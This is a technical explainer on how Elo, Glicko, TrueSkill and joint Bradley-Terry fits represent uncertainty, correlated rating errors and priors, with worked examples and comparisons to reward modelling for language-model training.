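For two newcomers, $c^2$ is $34.7 + 69.4 + 69.4 = 173.6$, so $c$ is 13.18. Their means are equal, so $t$ is 0, $v$ is 0.798 and $w$ is 0.637. This gives

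$$\mu_w' = 25 + \frac{69.4}{13.18} \times 0.798 \approx 29.2, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{69.4 \times (1 - 0.4 \times 0.637)} \approx 7.19$$

The loser's mean falls to 20.8, also with a standard deviation of 7.19. The drift term adds 0.007 to each variance, too little to change these figures.

If the newcomer had beaten an established player with a mean of 25 and a $\sigma$ of 1, the newcomer would have risen to 30.4 with a $\sigma$ of 6.34, and the established player would have lost only 0.08 points. As in Glicko, beating someone of known strength is better evidence of skill than beating someone of uncertain strength.

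Glicko and TrueSkill differ in how they turn the exact updated skill distribution back into a bell curve. Glicko uses the slope and curvature at the old rating, while TrueSkill matches the exact distribution's mean and variance. Glicko's new RD therefore depends on who played but not on who won, whereas TrueSkill's uncertainty shrinks more after an upset than after an expected win.

Winn gives an example in *A solution*, another chapter of the textbook. Jill has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40, Fred has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and performance noise is 5. If Jill wins, her mean rises to 140.1 and her standard deviation falls to 28.5. If Fred wins, the same formulas give her a mean of 75.7 and a standard deviation of 22.0. Fred's mean changes by less than a point either way.

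This refinement seems to have little effect on predictions. In simulations, *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* found that Glicko and TrueSkill predicted almost equally well. TrueSkill was very slightly worse once ratings had settled, even though the simulated results came from TrueSkill's own model of games.

### Sharing one result among a team

For a team game, TrueSkill uses the sum of a team's means in place of an individual player's mean, and $c^2$ includes the noise and uncertainty of everyone in the game. Each player's mean then moves in proportion to their own variance. Suppose everyone's mean is 25, and a newcomer joins three established players, each with a $\sigma$ of 1, to play four equally established opponents. If the newcomer's team wins, the newcomer gains 3.8 points and each teammate gains 0.05.

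The newcomer's $\sigma$ falls only to 7.43, compared with 6.34 after the head-to-head win, because seven other players added noise to the result. Microsoft Research compares the problem to weighing objects two at a time on a balance. If the same two objects always share a pan, nobody can learn which is heavier, and it is just as hard to tell which of two friends is better if they only play on the same team.

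The number of games TrueSkill needs to identify a player's skill depends heavily on the format. Microsoft estimates a minimum of 3 games per player in an eight-player free-for-all, 12 in head-to-head play, 46 in four-against-four and 91 in eight-against-eight. This assumes that the better side always wins, and real games can require up to three times as many. A free-for-all takes fewer games because each one ranks every player. If eight newcomers play one, the winner's mean rises to 36.8 with a $\sigma$ of 5.75, while the player in fourth place ends with a $\sigma$ of 4.87. The winner's skill is more uncertain because nobody finished above them to suggest an upper limit.

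Preference labels have a similar limitation. When a labeller chooses between two 20-sentence responses, the label gives one result for 40 sentences and doesn't show which sentences made the difference.

More detailed evidence would help, but using it can change what people try to do. In *Ranking and Matchmaking*, Graepel and Herbrich (2006) argued against using individual statistics in team games because players would pursue them at the team's expense. If the system rewarded capturing flags, for example, everyone would rush for the flag. Microsoft's later system, TrueSkill 2, does use individual scores, and as a result it identifies a new player's skill much faster.

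### Subtracting doubt on the leaderboard

Xbox Live's leaderboards ranked players by $\mu - 3\sigma$, so a newcomer started at 0, not 25, and had to earn a high place through results. In Microsoft Research's example, a player with a mean of 30 and a $\sigma$ of 5 scores 15 and ranks below a friend with a mean of 28 and a $\sigma$ of 2, who scores 22. Herbrich and colleagues call this score the 1% lower quantile, but for a bell curve, a player's skill has only about a 0.13% chance of lying below it.

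A player's score can rise because they get better results or because they play more. When one newcomer beats another, the winner's score rises from 0 to 7.6, but the loser's falls only to −0.8, because the smaller $\sigma$ offsets most of the drop in the mean.

A player can also drop in rank after a win. One player complained to Microsoft about dropping about 50 places after winning a four-person race against lower-ranked opponents. Before the race, the drift term had slightly increased the player's $\sigma$. The win was so predictable that it provided almost no evidence to shrink $\sigma$ again, so $\mu - 3\sigma$ fell.

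A leaderboard needs this kind of caution because it highlights the highest ratings. If it ranked players by $\mu$ alone, a few lucky newcomers could take the top places. Policy training also favors the highest scores, so some developers subtract an estimate of uncertainty from reward scores.

### The Halo 2 test

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from the beta test of the shooter Halo 2. For Elo, they used a constant $K$ of 24, and they treated the result of any game with more than two players as a set of two-player duels and averaged the updates. They measured how often each system wrongly predicted which of two teams would finish higher.

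In a separate challenge, each system selected the 20% of games it rated most evenly matched, and the other system had to predict their outcomes. If the selected games were even, the other system should have predicted them badly.

| Mode | Elo error, all games | TrueSkill error, all games | Elo error on TrueSkill's selection | TrueSkill error on Elo's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 33.2% | 32.4% | 40.6% | 30.8% |
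| Eight-player free-for-all | 32.1% | 30.8% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| Four against four | 34.9% | 35.2% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Eight against eight | 39.5% | 38.2% | 44.1% | 29.9% |

Across all games, TrueSkill's advantage was at most 1.3 percentage points, and Elo was slightly better in four-against-four games, most of which were capture-the-flag. TrueSkill also did not beat Elo in this mode in a related test, and the researchers suggested that adding up individual performances might be a poor model of such teams. A different $K$ might also have narrowed TrueSkill's lead in the other modes.

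This measure is a weak test of whether error bars help. In a two-player game, both systems predict that the player with the higher mean will win, however uncertain that mean is. Tracking $\sigma$ can therefore reduce the error only by producing better means. Forecasting 55% instead of 80% when the evidence is thin leaves the error unchanged.

The difference is much larger in the challenge. TrueSkill predicted the eight-against-eight games that were even by Elo's ratings with an error of 30%, which means many of them weren't even. Elo's small fixed steps probably explain much of this. Graepel and Herbrich found that, in the free-for-all mode, Elo ratings across the whole population were still bunched around the starting value, while TrueSkill's had spread out. Among players with at least 50 games, the two distributions began to match.

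TrueSkill's clearest advantage was speed. Herbrich and colleagues plotted the ratings of two of the highest-rated free-for-all players, whose TrueSkill ratings settled after about 10 games. Graepel and Herbrich report that Elo with a small step needed more than 100 games. A larger step would have made Elo faster but less stable. Two players are a small sample, and they started unusually far from the average, where a slow system does worst.

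### Eight data sets with small differences

Tang and colleagues, whose rejection of the Bradley-Terry model was discussed with Elo, ran a broader comparison. Each system forecast the chance of winning before each game, and the researchers measured the forecasts' average logistic loss, which does take confidence into account. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.693.

They also tested two richer models. Elo2k gives each player several numbers, so it can represent cycles in which differences in style lead A to usually beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Pairwise keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players.

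| Data set | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju (a board game) | 50 | 0.604 | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.635 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
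| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbots | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Glicko beat Elo on six of the eight data sets and TrueSkill beat Elo on five, mostly by less than 0.01. In chess, switching from Elo to TrueSkill roughly raises the typical probability given to the actual result from 52.8% to 53.2%. But even good forecasts improve little on a coin flip, because much of any game's result is unpredictable. TrueSkill's improvement over a coin flip in chess is about 15% larger than Elo's.

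The comparison may understate the value of tracking uncertainty. Elo's step size shrank as the total number of games grew, so this version already accounted crudely for accumulating evidence. The rules Tang and colleagues list for Glicko and TrueSkill also omit drift in skill, so a player's error bar could only shrink.

A large benefit for newcomers can also barely change the averages. The average chess player in the data had 125 games, so an improvement limited to the first ten would affect only 8% of that player's games.

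*A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) also reports results that vary by sport. Elo, Glicko and a related Kalman filter were almost tied in tennis, while models that track uncertainty beat Elo in football and chess. Football and chess games can end in draws, which the models handle differently, so error bars may not explain all of the improvement.

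### Why a truer model can predict worse

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model by splitting each data set at random. They fitted ratings to one half, then checked whether those ratings improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. If the model were correct, the added ratings would not have helped. This test found no violation in the chatbot or Hearthstone data, but a second test designed to detect cycles did, and so did a third that used running Elo ratings.

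The test could reject the model even if it were only slightly wrong, because the Go data contain almost 13 million games. Changes in players' skill over time could also cause a rejection, since the test assumes fixed strengths.

The model does make real errors, and richer models can represent what it misses. But the richer models still predicted worse on most of the data sets, because their extra parameters also have to be estimated from the data. Tang and colleagues divide the total loss into two parts. One is the loss of the best fixed version of the model, chosen with hindsight. The other, called regret, is the extra loss from having to learn while making forecasts.

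A richer model can lower the first part, but it usually increases regret. In a league of 1,000 players, Elo estimates 1,000 ratings, while Pairwise estimates 499,500 win rates. If each player has played 50 games, most pairs have never met, so Pairwise has little basis for estimating their win rates.

Tang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated 100,000 games from models that break the Bradley-Terry rule. Elo did well with 1,000 players (200 games each), but the richer models could overtake it with 100 players (2,000 games each). In the real data, Elo2k and Pairwise beat all three simpler systems only on the Hearthstone decks. The chatbots had even more games each, but the best possible Elo2k fit for them was hardly better than the best possible Elo fit.

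This helps explain a result that seems to conflict with theirs. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) gave each player a second number, called consistency. The rating gap between two players affects the prediction more when both are consistent. This improved predictions on many tables of win rates between game-playing programs, where most pairings had a known win rate. A typical player database has results for a much smaller share of pairings.

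Bertrand and colleagues also found that the best chess players, and to a lesser extent StarCraft players, could mostly be put in a consistent order. The Bradley-Terry model can fail even then, because it also requires that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C.

An error bar doesn't reveal this kind of failure. Tang and colleagues constructed a league in which player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, and each would beat player 5 in 99%. But players 2 and 3 never meet, and of the two, only player 3 plays player 5. Player 2 is connected to player 5 through player 4, whom player 2 beats in 70% of games and who is almost evenly matched with player 5 when they play.

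The odds rule turns this into a small advantage for player 2 over player 5. After 10,000 simulated games, the 90% interval for player 2's score was 0.72 to 1.17, while player 3's was 4.18 to 4.68. The intervals are far apart, but they rank the two players in the wrong order. They only reflect how much the scores would vary if the same kinds of games were played again, so they don't account for the missing evidence from a game between players 2 and 3.

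### Where tracking doubt pays

*Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* simulates twenty players who met in 10 random games a day for 100 days, with five newcomers replacing five of them after day 40. A system with a separate variance for each player learned fastest, both at the start and after the newcomers arrived. A system with one shared variance did very well at the start, when everyone had played equally often, but it adapted more slowly after day 40 because the newcomers needed larger rating updates than everyone else.

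When the simulated results became noisier, the advantage over an Elo-style fixed step almost disappeared. If each result contains little information, $\sigma$ falls slowly for everyone, so the best step sizes remain similar across players.

Individual error bars are therefore most useful when some items have far more evidence than others and each comparison is reasonably informative. They add little to forecasts in a settled league where everyone plays often. Evidence in preference data is uneven, since a reward model may have been trained on thousands of cover letters and one comic strip. But labellers agreed only about 63% to 73% of the time in the examples above, which limits how much one comparison can add.

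### What a tie means

TrueSkill treats a draw as evidence that two performances were nearly equal, so it moves the players' means closer together and reduces $\sigma$. If two newcomers draw, their means stay at 25, but each $\sigma$ falls from 8.33 to about 6.5. A win reduces $\sigma$ less because it shows only who performed better, while a draw limits the difference in both directions. Glicko counts a draw as half a win, so, as Duffield and colleagues point out, it doesn't give proper probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

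TrueSkill's update assumes that the chance of a draw depends only on the difference in skill, but Microsoft Research acknowledges that strong chess players draw more often than beginners do.

Chatbot comparisons are a harder test of the assumption. On public sites, people enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models, and pick a winner or declare a tie. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons, in which 30% to 40% of results were ties. They ran four rating systems with and without updating the ratings after ties, and both versions of each system had to predict the ties.

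Ignoring ties improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and data set. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online Bradley-Terry system, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Discarding the same number of results at random made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't come from making fewer updates.

The researchers suspected that ties are better evidence about the prompt than about the chatbots. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with the lowest difficulty rating and 1.35 times as likely on those with the lowest subjectivity rating. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong chatbot and a weak one will both say Paris, so the tie is little evidence of which would write a better essay.

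They also found that ties were hardly more common between chatbots with similar ratings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because TrueSkill's model predicts only a mild effect. At Xbox Live's noise setting, a gap of 100 Elo points reduces the chance of a tie by only about 6%. The experiment that ignored ties is more convincing because it tested how the updates affected the forecasts.

In the same study, Elo's accuracy was typically 3.6 percentage points below that of the other three systems, probably because of its settings, such as the step size, rather than its lack of error bars. The Bradley-Terry system also keeps no error bars, and its update rule after a win or loss has the same form as Elo's, but it matched Glicko-2 and TrueSkill.

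Ties on easy prompts are more useful for training reward models than for rating chatbots. A chatbot's rating covers all the prompts the chatbot might receive, so a tie on an easy one is poor evidence about the rating. A reward model, however, scores a particular response to a particular prompt. If a labeller says two explanations of vaccines are equally good, that is direct evidence that their scores should be close, even if the prompt was easy. Leaving such pairs out, as Bai and colleagues did with the weakest preferences, discards that evidence.

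However, the label "tie" has to mean "equally good". A labeller who can't judge two proofs may also choose "tie", and treating that answer as a draw would reduce the estimated uncertainty about the proofs even though nobody had learned anything about them. Offering separate answers for the two cases, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

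## Why is doubt about a gap not the sum of two error bars?

Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill don't track how the errors in different players' ratings are correlated. Forecasts depend only on the gaps between ratings, and two large errors in the same direction cancel when we subtract one rating from the other. A gap can therefore be much more certain than either rating.

### Two players who mostly play each other

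Dana and Eli join a chess server on the same day. The server starts each of them at the average rating, with a standard deviation of 281 Elo points. They play 48 games against each other, win 24 each, and play nobody else.

From these 48 games, we can estimate that the gap between Dana and Eli is close to zero, with a standard error of 50 points. But we learn little about how they compare with everyone else, because two beginners or two grandmasters could also split 48 games evenly. Each player's strength relative to the pool is still uncertain by 200 points, down from 281 only because two equal players are less likely to both be far from average than one player is. More games between them could never bring that uncertainty below 198.

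If $e_D$ and $e_E$ are the errors in the two ratings, the error in the gap is $e_D - e_E$. Its square is $e_D^2 + e_E^2 - 2e_De_E$, and averaging over the plausible strengths gives

$$\text{Var}(r_D - r_E) = \text{Var}(r_D) + \text{Var}(r_E) - 2\,\text{Cov}(r_D, r_E)$$

The covariance is the average product of the two errors, and it is positive if the errors tend to have the same sign. For Dana and Eli it is 38,750, a correlation of 0.97. The variance of the gap is $200^2 + 200^2 - 2 \times 38{,}750 = 2{,}500$, so its standard deviation is 50.

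Treating the two errors as independent drops the last term and gives 283, while adding the error bars gives 400. Both shortcuts occur in reward modeling. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) takes the square root of the summed variances, while the preference bounds in *RewardUQ* add the error bars, which allows for the worst case.

The standard error of the gap matters more for judging who is stronger than for predicting a single game. Suppose Dana had won a few more games and led by 60 points. If the standard error is 50, there is an 88% chance that Dana is the stronger player. If it is 283, the chance is only 58%. Dana's chance of winning their next game hardly changes, falling from 58% to 56%, because most of the doubt about a single game is outcome noise.

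### What one variance per player loses

If all 48 games fall in one rating period, Glicko's formulas give Dana and Eli an RD of 65 each, about a third of the correct 200. These RDs are too small because Glicko averages over the opponent's possible strengths separately for each game, as if Dana had faced 48 different strangers, when the same unknown strength affects all 48 results. Combining the two RDs gives a gap error of 92, which is nearly twice the right size. No single variance per player could give the right size for both the individual errors and the gap error.

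Evidence about one player also fails to change the other's rating. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* describes two players who start together and play only each other, until one of them plays established opponents and gets a new rating. The other player's rating should change too, but Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill don't change it. With the covariance above, Eli's rating should move 97% as far as Dana's. If a long series of tournaments showed that Dana was 300 points above average, Eli's rating should rise by about 290 points without Eli playing another game, and the uncertainty about Eli's strength should fall from 200 to about 50.

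A system that stores the full covariance matrix $V$ does this automatically. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* gives the update, which on the log-odds scale is

$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{V x\,(y - p)}{1 + p(1-p)\,\omega}, \qquad \omega = x^\top V x$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of everyone's ratings, $p$ is the first player's forecast chance of winning, and $y$ is 1 if they won and 0 if they lost. The vector $x$ has a 1 for the first player, a −1 for the second and zeros for everyone else, so $\omega$ is the variance of the gap. Each entry of $Vx$ is the covariance of one player's rating with that gap, so a game can also change the ratings of players who weren't in it.

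The matrix has $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries for $n$ players. That is 210 for a league of 20, but 23 billion for the 213,426 players in Coulom's data. Glicko would store fewer than half a million numbers for the same pool.

Using the full matrix doesn't always improve forecasts. In the 20-player simulation described earlier, the full matrix and a version with only one variance per player predicted almost equally well, which surprised the researchers. They found the same with real results from ice hockey, English football and American football.

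The schedules probably explain this. Simulated players met at random, and league teams face many different opponents, so any two competitors' errors have roughly the same covariance. A system can then make up for ignoring the covariance by storing smaller variances for everyone. Dana and Eli have an extreme version of the opposite kind of schedule.

### Fitting all the scores at once

The most direct way to keep the covariance is to estimate all the scores together. With a normal prior of standard deviation $s$ for each score, the log-probability of a full set of Bradley-Terry scores, given the results, is

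$$\sum_{\text{games}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}}) \;-\; \sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{2s^2} \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The first sum is highest for scores that make the actual results likely. The second pulls scores toward zero, so a player who has won every game doesn't get an infinite score.

The Laplace approximation finds the peak of this function and replaces the true distribution with a bell curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there. If players $i$ and $j$ have met $n_{ij}$ times and $p_{ij}$ is the fitted chance that $i$ wins, the curvature matrix $H$ has these entries:

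$$H_{ii} = \frac{1}{s^2} + \sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}), \qquad H_{ij} = -n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

The covariance matrix is the inverse of $H$. For Dana and Eli, in Elo points, it is

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 39{,}994 & 38{,}756 \\ 38{,}756 & 39{,}994 \end{pmatrix}$$

which gives the standard errors of 200 and 50. If two players have never met, their entry in $H$ is zero, but their covariance usually isn't, because common opponents connect them.

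Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its size, which is practical for a hundred chatbots but not for a large game server. The matrix for a reward model's final layer is small enough to invert. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the final layer of a trained reward model, which has about 512 weights. The covariance matrix for those weights has about 131,000 distinct entries, however many responses the model scores.

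A bell curve fits poorly when results are few and one-sided. Suppose a newcomer with a prior standard deviation of 350 points beats an average player whose strength is known exactly. The peak of the newcomer's distribution rises to 183 points above average, but its mean rises to 213 because the upper tail is longer. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) note in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* that calculating the mean typically requires an approximation or sampling.

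In 1993, Glickman used the Gibbs sampler to analyse games from the 1988–89 World Cup of chess. This method redraws the unknown quantities in turn, using the current values of the rest. Every draw contains a complete set of ratings, so the uncertainty of a gap is the spread, across draws, of the difference between the two ratings, and there is no need to calculate a covariance. The method avoids assuming a bell curve but takes many draws.

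### Whole-History Rating

Coulom wanted a joint fit that would work on a large server where players improve. Whole-History Rating gives each player a separate rating for every day they played, with a random walk linking one day to the next. It then looks for the most probable set of ratings for all players on all days.

The algorithm uses Newton's method to update each player's entire history in turn, and repeats this until the ratings settle. The random walk ties each day's rating directly only to the days before and after it, so the time an update takes grows in proportion to the length of the history. On 10.8 million games from the Go server KGS, 200 rounds took about seven minutes. Adding a new game takes less than a millisecond, because the algorithm updates only the two players involved and revisits everyone else from time to time.

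Coulom tuned several systems on 726,648 games and then counted how often each one's favourite won in 2,331,757 later games:

| System | Favourite won | Running time on the tuning games |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 55.12% | 0.4 s |
| Glicko | 55.52% | 0.7 s |
| TrueSkill | 55.54% | 0.4 s |
| Joint Bradley-Terry fit, fixed strengths | 55.67% | 89 s |
| Joint fit, older games count less | 55.70% | 90 s |
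| Whole-History Rating | 55.79% | 252 s |

Whole-History Rating beat TrueSkill by 0.26 percentage points, or about 6,000 games, but took about 600 times as long. The difference is too large to be chance. The joint fit with fixed strengths achieved about half of that gain even though it assumes nobody ever improves, so using all the games together helped about as much as modelling change. The server matched players of similar strength, which made prediction harder for every system and probably kept the differences small. Like the Halo 2 test, this measure doesn't account for how confident the forecasts were.

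Whole-History Rating calculates each player's error bar as if the opponents' estimated ratings were exactly right, because the full covariance matrix from the joint fit would be too large. With the same normal prior as before, this method would give Dana and Eli an error of 49 points each instead of 200.

### TrueSkill Through Time

TrueSkill processes each game only once. In *TrueSkill Through Time*, Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008) identify two problems this causes when the system rates historical players year by year. The ratings depend on the arbitrary order in which it processes games from the same year. And if a player beats someone who later turns out to be very strong, the system never raises the winner's rating to reflect that.

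Their version goes through the whole history forward and backward until the estimates stop changing. It stores each game's effect on the players' estimates and removes that effect before recalculating it, so that no game counts twice. The result is still a separate bell curve for each player in each year, without covariances between players.

Running TrueSkill Through Time on 3.5 million chess games, played by 206,059 people between 1850 and 2006, took less than 10 minutes and 6 GB of memory on an ordinary computer of the time. Landfried and Mocskos (2025) have since released versions for three programming languages in the software package *TrueSkillThroughTime*. These versions need only a few passes and can handle millions of observations on a low-end machine.

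It is harder to tell how much the backward passes improve predictions. Dangauthier and colleagues compared their system only with a naive model that gave every game the same chances of a win, draw or loss, and not with ordinary TrueSkill. Averaged over all the games, the typical probability given to the actual result rose from 29.9% to 32.4%. Giving each player an individual tendency to draw raised it to 35.2%, a slightly larger gain than everything else combined.

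### Error bars depend on where zero is

Game results determine only the gaps between ratings, not their overall level. If we removed the prior from the joint fit above, the curvature would be zero in the direction where all scores rise together, and $H$ would have no inverse. Glickman solves this by requiring the ratings to sum to zero. He also points out that this isn't enough if the pool splits into two groups that never play each other, because the results then determine the gaps within each group but not between the groups.

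The same limitation affects comparisons across time. Dangauthier and colleagues discuss two equally strong players who play only each other and learn of the same breakthrough in chess theory at the same time. Both improve, but their results look the same as before. The improvement might show up if they also played opponents who learned of the breakthrough later.

Because the zero is a convention, so is part of every individual error bar. Dana and Eli's 48 games can give any of these:

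| What counts as zero | Dana's error | Eli's error | Gap error if treated as independent | Actual gap error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server's average player | 200 | 200 | 283 | 50 |
| Eli | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| The average of Dana and Eli | 25 | 25 | 35 | 50 |

Only the gap's own error stays the same across the rows. Ignoring the covariance overstates the doubt about the gap in the first row and understates it in the third, where the two errors are always equal and opposite.

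### Reward models with different zeros

In reward modeling, each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero point, which can differ between members of an ensemble. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) warn in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the median or minimum of the members' scores meaningless.

Suppose three reward models score three answers to a question about descaling a kettle. Answer C is long and wrong, and only model 3 gives it a high score.

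| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 3 | −4 | −5 | −2 |
| Minimum of the three | −4 | −5 | −2 |
| Minimum after centring | −0.33 | −1.33 | −1 |

All three models score A exactly 1 higher than B. Yet their scores for A have a standard deviation of 3.6, which looks like serious disagreement. Taking the minimum score for each answer is supposed to protect against one model's mistake, but here it always uses model 3's score, because that model scores every answer lowest, and so it selects C. If we first centre the scores by subtracting each model's average over the three answers, taking the minimum selects A.

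Eisenstein and colleagues build the centring into training by adding a penalty to each model's loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)\big)^2$$

With a small positive $\eta$, this penalty pulls the average score of each training pair toward zero without constraining the gap between its two scores. All the ensemble members then have roughly the same zero point, at least on prompts like those in the training data. *RewardUQ* uses the same kind of penalty for one of its ensembles. Subtracting each model's average score over several responses to the same prompt, as in the kettle example, removes the offsets exactly, even on unfamiliar prompts.

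Two models can have the same average over all prompts and still differ by 3 points on one prompt and by −3 on another, so putting all the models on a common scale across the whole data set doesn't remove these prompt-level offsets. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits the expected disagreement in an ensemble into a part due to these offsets and a part due to errors about particular responses. The offsets affect how much the winning response's score overstates its quality, but not which response wins, so they drop out of the paper's bound on the quality lost by choosing the wrong response.

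Centring can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. If all three had given answer C as high a centred score as model 3 did, they would have agreed on the wrong answer.

### The error that policy training needs

Policy training also compares responses to the same prompt. In one common method, the policy writes several responses, and the training step makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Adding a constant to the whole group's scores changes nothing. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore ask how easily an error could push a response to the wrong side of the average. For a reward model whose last layer is a weighted sum of features $h$, the smallest change in the weights that would do so is

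$$\Delta_j = \frac{|r_j - \bar r|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar h$ are the group's average score and average features. Features that all the responses share have no effect on it. A theoretical guarantee in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) likewise depends on errors in the gap between the policy's response and a reference response to the same prompt.

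If the last layer's weights have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the variance of the gap between two responses' scores is $(\phi_1 - \phi_2)^\top \Sigma\,(\phi_1 - \phi_2)$, where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the responses' features. Suppose a reward model scores two explanations of vaccines, both written in Welsh, only one of which answers the question. The model has one feature for "in Welsh", whose weight has a standard deviation of 2, and one for "answers the question", whose weight has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors in the two weights are independent, each score is uncertain by about 2, but the gap is uncertain by only 0.2, because the error in the Welsh weight affects both scores equally and cancels.

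If labellers only compared Welsh responses with other Welsh responses, more data wouldn't shrink the first figure, because the "in Welsh" feature would cancel in every comparison. The calculation assumes that the model can recognise an answer as well in Welsh as in English. If it can't, the gap is uncertain too.

This affects developers who subtract an uncertainty penalty from each score. In the Welsh example, subtracting one standard deviation lowers the two scores by 2.01 and 2.00, which hardly changes the gap between them. If we instead measure both scores relative to the second response, the penalties are 0.2 and 0. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) allows this choice by subtracting a reference vector from all the features before calculating a cautious estimate of the reward. Subtracting this vector does not by itself change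 which policy scores best, but it can change the size of the uncertainty penalty.

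## What happens when most items have been compared only once?

The joint fits described above gave every score a normal prior. Without a prior, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to a few results can fail by producing infinite scores. Suppose Fay joins Ana, Ben and Cara's chess club and beats Cara in her only game. If Fay's score is 2 above Cara's, the model gives this result a probability of 88%. A gap of 5 raises the probability to 99.3%, and a larger gap always fits better. Fay's best-fitting score is therefore infinite, and the model predicts that she will beat everyone in the club every time.

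### When finite ratings exist

The mathematician L. R. Ford found the exact condition for finite ratings in 1957. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) write that the fit fails if we can split the players into two groups so that one group won every game between them. Fay is such a group on her own, and so is a player who has lost every game. Two clubs that never play each other also break the condition, because neither has lost a game to the other.

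*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition using arrows drawn from the winner to the loser of every game. Finite ratings exist only if we can follow arrows from any player to any other. Butler and Whelan use the same arrows to classify the forecast for each pair of players. If we can follow arrows both ways between two players, the forecast is strictly between 0 and 100%. If we can follow them only from Fay to Cara, the forecast gives Fay a 100% chance of winning. If we can't follow them either way, every forecast fits the results equally well.

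It isn't enough for games to link everyone, since Fay's single game links her to the whole club. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that nobody can check Ford's condition until the results are in. Statisticians have therefore looked for situations where it is likely to hold. An early result required many comparisons and a narrow range of strengths. The range matters because strong players often stay unbeaten by chance. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game has a 36% chance of winning the first 20.

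A fitting program may give no warning of this. It raises the unbeaten player's score a little on each pass until it reaches its maximum number of passes, so the rating it prints depends on that maximum.

### Priors and imaginary draws

The normal prior from the joint fits keeps every rating finite. Suppose two items have independent standard normal priors, and item 1 wins their only comparison. The log-probability of the scores is then

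$$\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \frac{r_1^2}{2} - \frac{r_2^2}{2} + \text{constant}$$

At the peak, the slopes are zero, so $r_1 = \sigma(-g)$ and $r_2 = -\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the gap $r_1 - r_2$. Subtracting gives

$$g = 2\,\sigma(-g), \qquad g \approx 0.67, \qquad \sigma(g) \approx 66\%$$

The fit now gives item 1 a 66% chance of winning again, not 100%. If we average over all the plausible gaps instead of using only the most probable one, the chance is 64%.

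Imaginary draws have a similar effect. Before fitting, we can add a few draws between each player and an imaginary average player whose score is fixed at zero, counting each draw as half a win and half a loss. Arrows then lead both ways between the imaginary player and everyone else, so Ford's condition always holds. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) likewise alters the table of wins and losses so that all players are connected, which guarantees a unique finite solution.

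Adding imaginary draws is a way of setting a prior. In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) recommends either a normal or a generalised logistic prior for each log-strength. The generalised logistic prior has exactly the same formula as the likelihood of equal numbers of wins and losses against an average player. With a completely flat prior, the posterior peaks at the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, including any infinite estimates.

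The two kinds of prior are easy to convert into each other. A draw against an equal opponent provides 0.25 units of information and a standard normal prior provides 1, so the prior is equivalent to about four imaginary draws. By the same calculation, Glicko's usual starting RD of 350 is equivalent to almost exactly one imaginary draw.

Whelan also asks that removing a team not change the prior for the remaining teams. Draws against a fixed average player meet this condition, but an imaginary win and loss between every pair of players would not. The second method would also start each player in a league of 1,000 with 1,998 imaginary games.

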